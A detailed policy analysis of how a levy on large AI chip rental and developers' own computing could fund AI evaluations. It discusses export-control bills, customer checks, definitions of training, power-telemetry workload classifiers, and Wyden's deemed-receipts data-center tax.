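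American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can often rent the same chips through the cloud. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would allow the Commerce Department to control this kind of use. The text in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers a foreign person's access to controlled items over a network if Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. One sponsor told the House that Commerce could then require a license before a Chinese firm rented a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center.

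The bill doesn't require customer checks, but a provider could hardly comply with the license rules without them. Its definition also covers negligent access, so a provider's ignorance would not always excuse it.

The differences between the House and Senate versions affect which customers a provider would have to identify. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, the Senate text covers people and companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Hong Kong and Macau, and only when they rent basic computing infrastructure. The House text covers foreign persons in general and seems to extend to finished software, which could include access to AI models. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms, where a customer can train a model without handling the machines.

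The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including Ron Wyden, who also drafted the tax on data-center operators. At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the measure a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. As of December, it still appears to be waiting in the Senate. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If it does pass, nothing will change for providers until Commerce writes the detailed rules.

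A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Voluntary reports would be no use for a levy, because the authority needs every large invoice to get the total right.

Export controls could also shrink the levy's base. IAPS cites reports that Chinese users may rent computing equivalent to 670,000 H100s, which would cost about $16 billion a year at the October price. If half of that came from American providers and the government blocked it, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $8 million less a year.

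### What a levy could leave out

None of these checks would give a tax authority what it needs. The Commerce proposal falls furthest short because it exempts American companies with American owners, and most of the developers that would pay a US levy are American. It also covers how a customer pays but not how much. The table compares the proposal with Egan and Heim's scheme and with what a levy would need.

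| Information | Egan and Heim | Commerce proposal | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American customers | Yes, above the threshold | Only with foreign beneficial owners | Yes, if large |
| Taxpayer number | Yes, or an equivalent | Not in the required list | Yes |
| People who own the company | Yes, with personal details | Yes, if foreign | Only if needed to link companies |
| Parent and sister companies | Partly, through the owners | Partly, through the owners | Yes |
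| Amount of rental | Chip-hours | No | Dollars and chip-hours |
| Resellers | Yes, where relevant | Yes, if foreign | Yes |
| Purpose of the computing | General description | Reports on some large training runs | No |
| Internet addresses | As a possible warning sign | Yes | No |

For example, security checks and tax checks should treat owners differently. A security check looks for people who might influence a company, so a 25 percent stake is enough to matter. If the same investor owns 30 percent of two developers, a security official would want to know the investor's name in both cases. A tax official should still treat the developers as separate customers, because the investor doesn't control either of them.

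### Objections about cost and privacy

Identity checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect a cloud scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a few customers at a few large providers. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and the provider may already check that the customer can pay.

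That reply doesn't work for the Commerce proposal, which would require providers to find out whether even free trial users were foreign. According to DWT, Commerce believed that providers were already taking many of these steps, but it asked for comments on the cost. A small company with thousands of cheap accounts would have had much more reason to object than Amazon. A levy with a $10 million reporting minimum would spare both the small accounts and most small providers.

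Privacy is a more difficult objection. Cloud providers promise not to look at their customers' work, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the data. Egan and Heim warn that rules that seriously affected privacy would provoke a backlash from the industry, and compare the issue to the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016. They also fear that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued secrecy would move to countries with looser rules. They reply that a provider can do the checks without looking at any code or data, using information it already has, such as the number and type of chips, how they are connected and how long the customer used them.

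A levy can go further, since the provider wouldn't have to ask what the chips were for. But the rental figures alone are sensitive. A competitor that learned a developer had doubled its rental in a month could guess that a large training run had started. The developer would worry much more about that than about a charge of 0.1 percent.

The Commerce proposal required providers to limit access to their records, for example by encrypting them, but let providers share information about threats with one another. Tax records have stronger protection, because US law generally forbids tax officials to disclose what they learn from returns, even to other agencies, except for purposes listed in the law. That protection is a good reason to send the reports to the tax authority rather than to a security agency or the evaluation fund. The fund needs the money and perhaps a yearly total, but not each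 developer's monthly bill.

Developers already publish some information about their computing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing between different uses and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. But voluntary disclosure doesn't settle the objection, because a company that chooses what to publish and when has more control over its secrets than one that must report every month.

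If a government adopted both a levy and a security check, the cloud provider could do a single identity check for both, then send the rental figures only to the tax authority and the security information only to Commerce. Asking for a customer's name, parent company and taxpayer number only once would save everyone money. Combining the reports as well would be a mistake, because a developer that risks losing its chips over an answer has a much stronger reason to hide its owners than one that risks a small charge.

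## Telling AI training from other work

A levy on all accelerator rental above the threshold applies whatever the chips are used for. A legislature might prefer to tax only AI training, because training produces new frontier models, or to exempt customers who don't use their chips for AI. Either version would need a legal definition of the taxed work, and someone would have to check which jobs fit it. Even if the definition is clear, whether a job fits may depend on facts that only the customer knows.

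### What the law could count as training

The simplest definition of training is any computing that uses data to set or change the parameters of a machine-learning model. Existing laws don't settle whether this definition is good enough for a tax, because they use the total computing that went into one model to determine whether it is large enough to regulate. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error) or other material changes.

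The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers of the largest models should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The table compares the simple definition with this more detailed European approach for five kinds of job.

| Job | Changes a model's parameters? | Counts under the European guidelines? |
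|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data | No | Yes |
| Failed training run | Yes | Probably not |
| Weather simulation | No | No, unless a model learns from it |
| Film rendering | No | No |

Fine-tuning is the easiest case. The levy's spending threshold makes it unnecessary to exempt small amounts of fine-tuning, though a law could still do so. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. That is about 21 million H100 hours by the earlier estimate, or $57 million in rental fees.

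Generating training data is harder to tell from other work. Developers often have one model write examples, keep the best and train another model on them. The first model's parameters don't change while it writes. The European Commission counts this computing unless the data is public, including the computing for examples the developer throws away. This is a reasonable rule, but a cloud provider couldn't apply it, because writing training examples involves the same computing as answering customers' questions. The only difference is what the developer does with the text afterwards.

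The Commission leaves out computing that helps a developer only by teaching its staff something, such as exploratory research. This exception probably covers abandoned training runs. It makes sense for judging how capable one model is, but in a tax it could decide whether a developer pays anything. The developer in the earlier example spent $285 million on three training runs and $315 million on experiments. Suppose the law taxed only training above $500 million a year, and all the experiments involved training. The developer would owe $100,000 if the experiments counted, because its training would total $600 million, and nothing if they didn't. Exempting experiments would give developers a reason to describe successful runs as experiments, so a training levy should cover every attempt.

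Conventional weather forecasting is not training, because the computer solves equations for wind, pressure and temperature and no model learns from data. But some forecasters now use neural networks that learn from past weather. Training such a network fits the simple definition, even though it is unrelated to frontier AI. If a company runs the equations mainly to produce examples for its network, the simulation resembles the private training data that the Commission counts.

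Film rendering turns a description of a scene into pictures, so it isn't training either. But a studio that fine-tunes an image model on its own drawings is training. Some newer graphics methods also fit a small neural network to photographs of a scene. The simple definition covers this work, although hardly anyone would want an AI safety levy to apply to it. A law could limit the definition to general-purpose models, but then the provider would have to know what kind of model the customer was training.

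Some definitions are impossible to apply until the work is finished. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, for example, the duty to report a training run depended on what the resulting model could do. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* points out that providers would need a clearer technical definition they could measure beforehand. Counting operations is more practical but still imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, which is good enough to decide whether a model is very large. If a tax return allowed the same margin, a developer with $100 million of training could report $77 million.

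### What a provider can see without reading customer data

A provider can learn a good deal about a job from the outside. Heim and colleagues divide the information into several levels:

- **Billing records** show which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long.
- **Measurements of the whole cluster** include power use and network traffic between machines. Providers already collect these to keep their equipment working.
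- **Measurements inside each machine** show how busy the accelerators and their memory are. Some providers collect these too.
- **The customer's code and data** would settle most questions, but providers normally don't look at them.

The first three levels are useful because training has an unusual rhythm. A large training run repeats the same steps many thousands of times:

1. Each chip runs some examples through the model and measures the errors.
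2. It works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much computing as the first step.
3. The chips exchange their results over the network.
4. They update the parameters and start again with new examples.

A finished model answers questions by running text through its parameters, without calculating or making changes to them. Its workload rises and falls with the number of users, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. Training usually needs more memory for a model of the same size, because the chips have to store the planned changes as well as the parameters. It also produces heavy, regular traffic between machines but little traffic to the internet.

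Power use clearly distinguishes training from other work. During training, thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, all in step. According to earlier research cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), the spare power capacity that operators of cloud data centers could safely use for extra machines was about 3 percent for training, because the chips peak together, and about 21 percent for inference.

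Reinforcement learning can look like inference because the model spends much of its training time generating answers. It then updates its parameters based on the results. A levy on hourly cloud bills that covered only the updates would miss much of the cost of training.

### Experiments on recognizing training

Workload classification uses these outside signals to infer what kind of job a chip is running. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described research on more than 3,000 jobs in which software identified the type of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted that commercial clouds would get the same results, because researchers had run most of the test jobs on a few kinds of machine. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Three studies from 2026 improve on this evidence.

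In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia's chips report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the chips. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included film rendering, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines.

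Their classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a job by applying a series of tests to the measurements. Using 30 seconds of readings from runs that were not in its training data, it identified whether a chip was training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well. When the researchers left a GPU model out of the training data, the classifier still recognized ordinary training on that model, with at least 99 percent accuracy in each case.

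Telling AI training from other work requires readings over time because a single measurement can mislead. In one test, Rahman and Tajdari compared how much arithmetic each job did with how much data it moved. On this measure, 101 of 286 setups that were not training looked the same as training.

The main weakness of this evidence is that no test used more than eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. The researchers expect large runs to be easy to recognize because the chips have to communicate so much, but they haven't tested this. They also left out two common kinds of cloud work, ordinary data processing and AI services that answer many users at once. They tested only Nvidia chips, so the results may not apply to the Google and Amazon chips that some frontier developers rent.

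In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and taking ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

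The clearest sign of training was a drop in power while the chip updated the model's parameters, a step it spends mostly waiting for its memory. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every recording of training contained at least one complete update. A five-second recording could miss this sign if a real run went longer than that between updates. An outside probe is most useful when the inspector doesn't trust the owner of the chips, as might be the case with a developer's private data center. A cloud provider controls its own machines and can usually rely on their built-in readings.

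In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a single power meter could detect training anywhere on a site. Their method looks for power that rises and falls regularly, roughly once a second, and follows this pattern as the speed of the training run drifts. They tested it on simulated five-minute recordings in which one large job, either training or inference, used 90 percent of the power for AI and several smaller training jobs used the rest. The method detected at least 96 percent of the large training jobs, with false alarms on 1 percent of the large inference jobs. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

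Real data centers might give worse results. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to design the simulation of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. They also stress that the meter detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so a large batch of inference jobs with a similar rhythm could be mistaken for training. Even a perfect result would be little use for billing, because one meter covers every customer on the site and doesn't show how much each of them spent on training.

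In all three studies, accuracy was lower on some jobs that the researchers had deliberately disguised.

### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor tax assessor

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training (its recall) and correctly cleared 96.9 percent of everything else (its specificity). Both rates are high, but the number of wrong tax bills also depends on how much of the work is training.

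Suppose a provider's large customers run 100,000 jobs in a year and 5 percent of them are training. The classifier flags 4,945 of the 5,000 training jobs. It also wrongly flags 2,907 of the other 95,000 jobs, or about 3.1 percent, so 37 percent of the 7,852 jobs it flags are not training.

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, fewer than 3 percent of the flags were wrong. The share was lower because about three-fifths of their runs were training, which left much less other work for the classifier to misjudge. The table shows how the share of wrong flags changes with the mix of jobs.

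| Share of jobs that are training | Training jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 989 | 3,029 | 75 percent |
| 5 percent | 4,945 | 2,907 | 37 percent |
| 20 percent | 19,780 | 2,448 | 11 percent |
| 50 percent | 49,450 | 1,530 | 3 percent |

A high spending threshold would help, because frontier developers probably do more training than the average cloud customer. But if just 5 percent of their jobs were training, 95 percent of the classifier's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.3 percent of the other jobs. That is less than a tenth of its present error rate.

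A levy is charged on spending, though, and jobs vary widely in cost. Suppose the average training job costs $100,000 and the average other job $5,000. The classifier then flags $494.5 million of training and $14.5 million of other work, so only 3 percent of the flagged spending is not for training. If instead the average training job costs $10,000 and the average other job $20,000, perhaps because many of the other jobs run models that serve users for months, 54 percent of the flagged spending is not for training.

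Even these averages hold only if mistakes are equally likely on cheap and expensive jobs. At a levy rate of 0.1 percent, a wrong flag on a $5,000 job would cost the customer $5, and nobody would bother to appeal, but a wrong flag on $150 million of inference would cost $150,000. Missing a single large training run could cost the fund a similar amount.

Checking a job repeatedly would remove only some of the errors. A 30-day job contains 86,400 periods of 30 seconds. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of them would flag the job more than 2,600 times, so a single flag couldn't be enough to trigger the levy. The law could require flags for most of the job's running time, which would remove random errors. But if a certain kind of inference regularly looks like training, a customer running it would still be wrongly billed every month.

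Someone would also have to set the confidence threshold at which the classifier flags a job. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to catch more of it, while a provider would want to avoid flagging legitimate customers. If the classifier is used for a tax, the threshold affects what customers owe. A provider competing for their business would have a reason to be lenient, so the law or the tax authority would have to set the threshold.

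### Four ways to tax a mixed bill

Large customers often use rented chips for several purposes. Suppose a company rents $1.2 billion of accelerators in a year, with $600 million going to training, $500 million to running AI models and $100 million to film rendering. The levy is 0.1 percent of the amount by which spending covered by the law exceeds $500 million.

| Design | Levy in this example | Main errors | Privacy cost | Likely disputes |
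|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax all accelerator rental | $700,000 | Non-AI work pays too | Low: the bill is enough | Which charges are for accelerators |
| Tax all rental and refund proven non-AI use | $600,000 | False claims; small users don't claim | Only claimants share job records | Whether the work used AI |
| Tax training that customers declare | $100,000 if honest | Customers understate training | Auditors see records of some jobs | What counts as training |
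| Tax what a classifier flags | About $112,000 | False flags and missed training | Constant monitoring of all large customers | Whether large flags are correct |

The figure for the classifier assumes its errors are spread evenly across spending. If the classifier identified all the training correctly but also labeled one $150 million inference job as training, the company would owe $250,000, two and a half times the correct amount.

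Taxing all large accelerator rental is the best design for a small levy because it has the lowest running costs and neither the provider nor the tax authority has to find out what the customer is doing. It could make a film studio or weather service pay for AI safety tests that have nothing to do with its work, but the threshold already excludes nearly all such companies. In this example, the rendering adds only $100,000 to a bill of $1.2 billion.

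Limiting the levy to training would also raise less money. In the example, the base falls from $700 million to $100 million, so the rate would have to increase to 0.7 percent to raise the same amount. Hiding a dollar of training would then save the company seven times as much in levy, and each wrong flag would cost a customer seven times as much. The legislature could lower the threshold instead, but then more companies would have to divide their bills between training and other work.

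If lawmakers insist on exempting non-AI work, refunds are the best way to do it. The fund receives the money first, and only companies that want a refund have to explain what they used the computing for. A studio could support its claim with software licenses, job schedules and the film itself. In time, it might also use confidential computing, which Heim and colleagues describe as a way for customers to prove certain facts about a job without revealing their code or data. They caution that nobody has yet fully tested these methods in commercial use. Most claims would be small. A studio that proved it had spent $10 million on rendering would get back $10,000, which might not cover its accountant's fees. At a rate of 2 percent, the refund would be $200,000 and false claims would be more tempting.

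Refunds would still require a rule for jobs that mix AI with other work. A renderer may produce a rough picture by ordinary calculation and then use a neural network to clean it up. The tax authority could split such a job by chip-hours, but it would be simpler to treat the whole job as non-AI work if the neural network used less than, say, a tenth of the time.

Customer declarations are the most practical choice if the levy must apply only to training. Businesses already sign similar statements for sales tax, for example to certify that they are buying goods for resale. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a US government rule collected in AGORA, also relied on signed statements. It required some foreign buyers of advanced chips to certify that they wouldn't use the chips to provide cloud services that let companies from outside a list of approved countries train certain powerful models.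 That rule is no longer in effect. It required a promise about future use, whereas a levy would need a yearly account of how much the customer spent on training.

Audits and fines have to make misreporting unprofitable. Suppose a developer saves $200,000 in levies by reporting $200 million of training as inference. If auditors catch one such case in five, removing the expected gain requires a fine of at least $800,000 on top of the unpaid levy. An auditor could compare the declaration with job schedules and the provider's measurements, and ask for code only if they disagreed. Even this limited audit might require the developer to reveal how it trains its models, and it would care far more about keeping that secret than about saving a few hundred thousand dollars.

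A classifier would be more useful for choosing these audits than for writing bills. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which the provider collects declarations, checks them automatically and investigates when the result is unclear. If the classifier wrongly flags an inference job, the customer has to answer a question instead of appealing a tax bill. The 37 percent of flags that were wrong in the earlier calculation would waste some of the auditors' time, but the auditors could start with the most expensive jobs.

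Charging the levy on whatever a classifier flags is the worst of the four designs. A customer could hardly check its bill, because a classifier such as Rahman and Tajdari's uses 166 features of the measurements. To win an appeal, the customer might have to reveal the code that the classifier was supposed to keep private. The measurements can also be sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed the design of AI models and even users' text, so a provider would have to limit how much detail it recorded and how long it kept the records. The classifier would also need regular updates to handle new chips and training methods, and each update could change what customers owed without a change in the law.

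## Clusters that developers own

A levy on chip rental would cost Google nothing for the chips that train and run Gemini, because Google owns them and gets no rental bill. The token tax has a similar gap, and *Position* lists self-hosted models as an unsolved problem.

A law can close the gap by treating a company that uses its own chips as if it had rented them to itself. Setting the price is difficult because nobody has sold anything. American excise law has long had rules for setting a price on goods in such cases, and a Senate proposal of August 2026 includes rules for data centers.

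### How much computing developers own

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. It counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two. The last column of the table draws mainly on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

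| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Likely range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nearly all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Presumably mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Presumably mostly Meta's own, with some rented since late 2025 |
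| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for 3.2 million of that, so a rental levy would miss roughly half of the computing.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A levy of 0.1 percent on spending above $500 million would have cost it $15.5 million. DeepMind was using about nine-tenths as much computing as OpenAI by the end of that year, but it would have owed nothing because it runs on Google's own clusters.

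OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic's spending was reportedly rising to $6 billion a quarter. Together that comes to $74 billion a year, so the earlier assumption of a $100 billion rental market looks reasonable and may be low. But a fund relying on rental would then get most of its income from two companies. Both are reportedly interested in owning chips, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPUs in 2026. If OpenAI moved half of its $50 billion of computing onto its own machines, the fund would lose $25 million a year.

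The levy alone would hardly cause such a move. A developer that rents $10 billion of accelerators a year would save $9.5 million by owning them all, but it would first have to spend tens of billions on chips and buildings. At a 2 percent rate, it would save $190 million, which might affect a close decision. With a small levy, the more serious problem is fairness, because Google's competitors would pay for tests of Gemini.

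Ownership figures alone don't show how much computing power companies use themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, but much of it was for rent. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total, and says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud division. That half includes running Gemini for business customers, so not all of it is rental.

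The same machines can also switch categories. xAI used its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A 0.1 percent levy on that rent would raise up to $15 million a year, but it would have raised nothing if xAI had kept using the chips itself.

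### Own use as a sale in excise law

Under the levy, "own use" means any computing a company does on accelerators that it or its corporate group owns. This includes Google running Gemini for paying users. Idle capacity also counts, as it does with rented chips.

Meta is a harder case because it uses many of its accelerators to choose posts and advertisements. Outside estimates in mid-2025 put the split between this work and frontier AI at about even. Exempting the recommendation systems would mean sorting Meta's jobs by purpose, which raises the same difficulties as telling training from other work. A levy on all rented accelerators, whatever their purpose, should therefore also cover all use of accelerators that companies own.

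The same problem has arisen with taxes on manufacturers. Suppose a company owes a tax on every medical scanner it sells, then opens a clinic and uses some of its scanners there. Under Section 4218 of the US Internal Revenue Code, the company owes tax on those too. According to Tax Notes' *Sec. 4218 Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale*, a company that makes or imports a taxable article and uses it owes the tax "in the same manner as if such article were sold by him."

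Another part of the section, which appears in FindLaw's *Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale*, bases the tax on the price at which manufacturers and importers ordinarily sell the same or similar articles. The United States once taxed medical devices at 2.3 percent, but Congress repealed the tax for sales after 2019, according to GovInfo. Under that tax, the maker of a scanner that normally sold for $1 million would have owed $23,000 whether it sold the machine or used it in its own clinic.

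Section 4218 makes an exception when the company uses the article to make another taxable product, since the tax on the finished product already covers the part. A levy needs a matching exception because when Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, Google is using its own chips to provide a service, but Anthropic's bill already includes the levy.

The rule for manufacturers is a model for the levy but does not already apply to it. The rule covers physical goods on which Congress has placed an excise tax, and computing is a service. Congress would have to write a new provision for the levy.

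That provision could copy the pricing rule and value a developer's own use at the market rental price. However, the valuation would depend heavily on which price the tax authority chose. A million H100s would cost $24 billion a year to rent at October's price of $2.74 an hour, but a customer on a contract of five years or more might pay only $6 billion to $12 billion.

### Wyden's formula for data centers

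Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan on August 6, 2026 that uses costs instead. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, outlines the plan for comment before anyone drafts a bill. Besides imposing the gross receipts tax on data-center operators, the plan would end several tax breaks for new data centers.

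For the largest companies, the tax would work as follows.

1. Officials identify the data center's operator. This is generally the company that runs and maintains the site and can sell its services, even if another company owns the building.
2. They add up the site's actual gross receipts, which is what it earned from selling those services.
3. They calculate its deemed minimum receipts, a value set by formula. The formula adds part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's expenses, such as rent, wages and electricity, and then adds a profit markup that reflects returns in the technology industry.
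4. They take whichever figure is greater, the actual receipts or the deemed minimum.
5. They apply a low single-digit percentage rate to it.

A company that uses its whole site itself has no receipts, so it would pay the levy on the deemed minimum. The white paper compares the method to "cost-plus" transfer pricing, which tax authorities use when one part of a multinational company sells to another. Because the authorities can't trust the invoice price, they start from the seller's costs and add a normal profit.

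The deemed minimum would apply to two kinds of company, and the white paper gives an illustrative threshold for each. A "massive data center operator" might be a company whose data-center assets originally cost more than $25 billion, and the rule would cover every site it owns, leases or operates. A "major data center payor" might be a company that buys at least $2 billion of data-center services a year, and the rule would cover any site where it uses more than half the services.

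The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers, and small corporate IT departments whose companies don't sell AI or cloud services. For all but the largest companies, it would also exempt the share of a site's equipment in place before 2024. If a site had $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent.

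On October 23, Wyden released draft legislative text for the data-center taxes. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), adds research and development credits to the list of tax breaks that data centers would lose. It doesn't mention a rate or size thresholds.

### The formula applied to one site

Suppose a developer spends $9 billion on servers that last five years and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. The yearly cost of these assets is $1.8 billion plus $0.2 billion, or $2 billion. Electricity, wages and other expenses come to $0.8 billion. With a markup of 20 percent, a figure chosen only for this example, the site's deemed receipts are:

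($2 billion + $0.8 billion) × 1.2 = $3.36 billion

A 0.1 percent levy on this amount is $3.36 million. If the developer has no other computing, the first $500 million is exempt and the levy falls to $2.86 million. A 2 percent tax on the whole amount, which would fit Wyden's "low single-digit" description, is $67.2 million.

The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Deemed receipts | Levy at 0.1 percent |
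|---|---|---|
| None | $3.36 billion | $3.36 million |
| Servers last four years | $3.90 billion | $3.90 million |
| Servers last six years | $3.00 billion | $3.00 million |
| Markup of 10 percent | $3.08 billion | $3.08 million |
| Markup of 30 percent | $3.64 billion | $3.64 million |
| Servers cost $5 billion | $2.40 billion | $2.40 million |

The range is much narrower than the fourfold spread in market prices, which is a good reason to prefer the formula. But the law would have to specify the lifetime of servers, because American companies can currently deduct their whole cost from taxable profit in the first year. If the formula followed that rule, the site's deemed receipts would be $12 billion in the first year and $1.2 billion in each of the next four.

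The last row of the table is relevant to Google, which designs its own chips and so avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. It would owe less than a competitor that bought equally powerful chips from Nvidia. This seems tolerable, since customers with cheaper cloud providers also owe less under a rental levy.

Costs are also fairly easy to check from outside. A developer's spending on chips, electricity and construction appears as revenue in its suppliers' accounts, which an inspector can use to test the figures in the formula. This is useful because a developer that uses its own site has no customer whose records an inspector could compare with the developer's.

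Wyden's illustrative thresholds would not suit an evaluation levy. The site in this example cost $13 billion, well under the $25 billion threshold, and its owner buys no data-center services from anyone else. The deemed minimum would therefore not apply, and because the actual receipts would be zero, the owner would owe nothing. A levy that begins at $500 million of rental should also begin at $500 million of deemed receipts, which for a site like this one corresponds to assets of about $1.9 billion.

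Rental and own use should also count toward a single threshold. Otherwise, a developer with $400 million of each would owe nothing. With the two combined, it would owe $300,000, the levy on the $300 million above the threshold.

Another problem arises when the owner uses half of the site and rents the other half to an outside developer for $2.2 billion. The white paper's test compares the rent with the deemed receipts of the whole site and taxes the larger amount, $3.36 billion. A levy should treat the halves separately. The outside developer would owe it on $2.2 billion and the owner on $1.68 billion, half the deemed receipts. The base would then be $3.88 billion, and profit on the rented half wouldn't reduce the amount taxed for the owner's use.

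### Leased buildings and sales between affiliates

A developer can lease a whole building and install its own chips, as Meta plans to do at Hyperion. Wyden's plan taxes the operator and counts rent among the operator's expenses. If the developer in the example paid $300 million a year in rent instead of $200 million for its own buildings, its deemed receipts would rise to $3.48 billion, so it would gain nothing by leasing.

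The lease may instead include the chips. A hyperscaler sometimes agrees, before construction begins, to rent every server in a data center for many years. This is ordinary accelerator rental, and the landlord can add the levy to the bill. But if, for example, the tenant also guarantees the landlord's loans and in return pays only $2.9 billion a year for a site with deemed receipts of $3.36 billion, the guarantee is part of the payment. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff would apply the deemed minimum when such financing amounts to control of the site. In this example, that would add $460 million to the levy's base and $460,000 to the bill.

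The operator rule works less well if a developer leases chips from a finance company and pays a contractor to run the site, because the developer, not the contractor, has the right to the site's services. Wyden's plan seems to make the contractor liable, so a contractor earning perhaps $100 million in fees could owe tax on $3.36 billion. An evaluation levy should charge the developer, because it decides what the chips do, and count the chip lease only once.

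Sales between affiliates offer a simpler way to reduce the levy. A developer could put its data center into a subsidiary that charges it $1.5 billion a year, well below cost. A levy on that invoice would be only $1.5 million. Under the "greater of" test, the levy would still be the full $3.36 million.

Partly owned customers are less clear-cut. The white paper mentions operators that own a "substantial share" of a customer but doesn't define the share, because the deemed minimum covers all of a very large operator's sites, whoever the customers are. Such a broad rule would be unfair in a levy on customers. A developer with no ties to its provider might negotiate a low price during a chip surplus and then owe the levy on money it never paid. The levy should use the deemed minimum only for an operator's own use, companies in the same group and customers with financial ties above a stated level.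 Where a reliable market price exists for a partly owned customer's chips, that price would be a better test.

Wyden's tax could still favor companies that own both the buildings and the servers. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, points out that gross receipts taxes apply at every stage of production. At Abilene, Crusoe develops and leases out the buildings, and Oracle runs the servers. If both counted as operators, a 2 percent tax on the bills in the earlier example would be $400,000 a month for Crusoe and $2 million for Oracle. A single company that did both jobs and charged OpenAI the same $100 million would owe only $2 million.

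### Charging for chips when they are sold

Lawmakers could avoid deemed receipts by charging the levy when the maker or importer sells accelerators, much like the computer-equipment tax and the chip tariff on Ramzanali's list. The charge would be the same whether the buyer rented the chips out or used them itself.

Chips are physical goods, so the existing rules for manufacturers would fit them well. Google has other companies make its TPUs, but it could still owe the charge. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a company that supplies the materials and keeps title to the goods counts as the manufacturer even if another company makes them. If Google only imported the finished chips, section 4218 would still cover its use of them. CustomsMobile's *Tax on use by manufacturer, producer, or importer* shows that the regulations also treat a lease as a sale, so a chipmaker couldn't avoid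 the charge by leasing its chips.

The rate could be very low. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If half of that went to accelerators, a worldwide charge of 0.02 percent on accelerator sales would raise $100 million.

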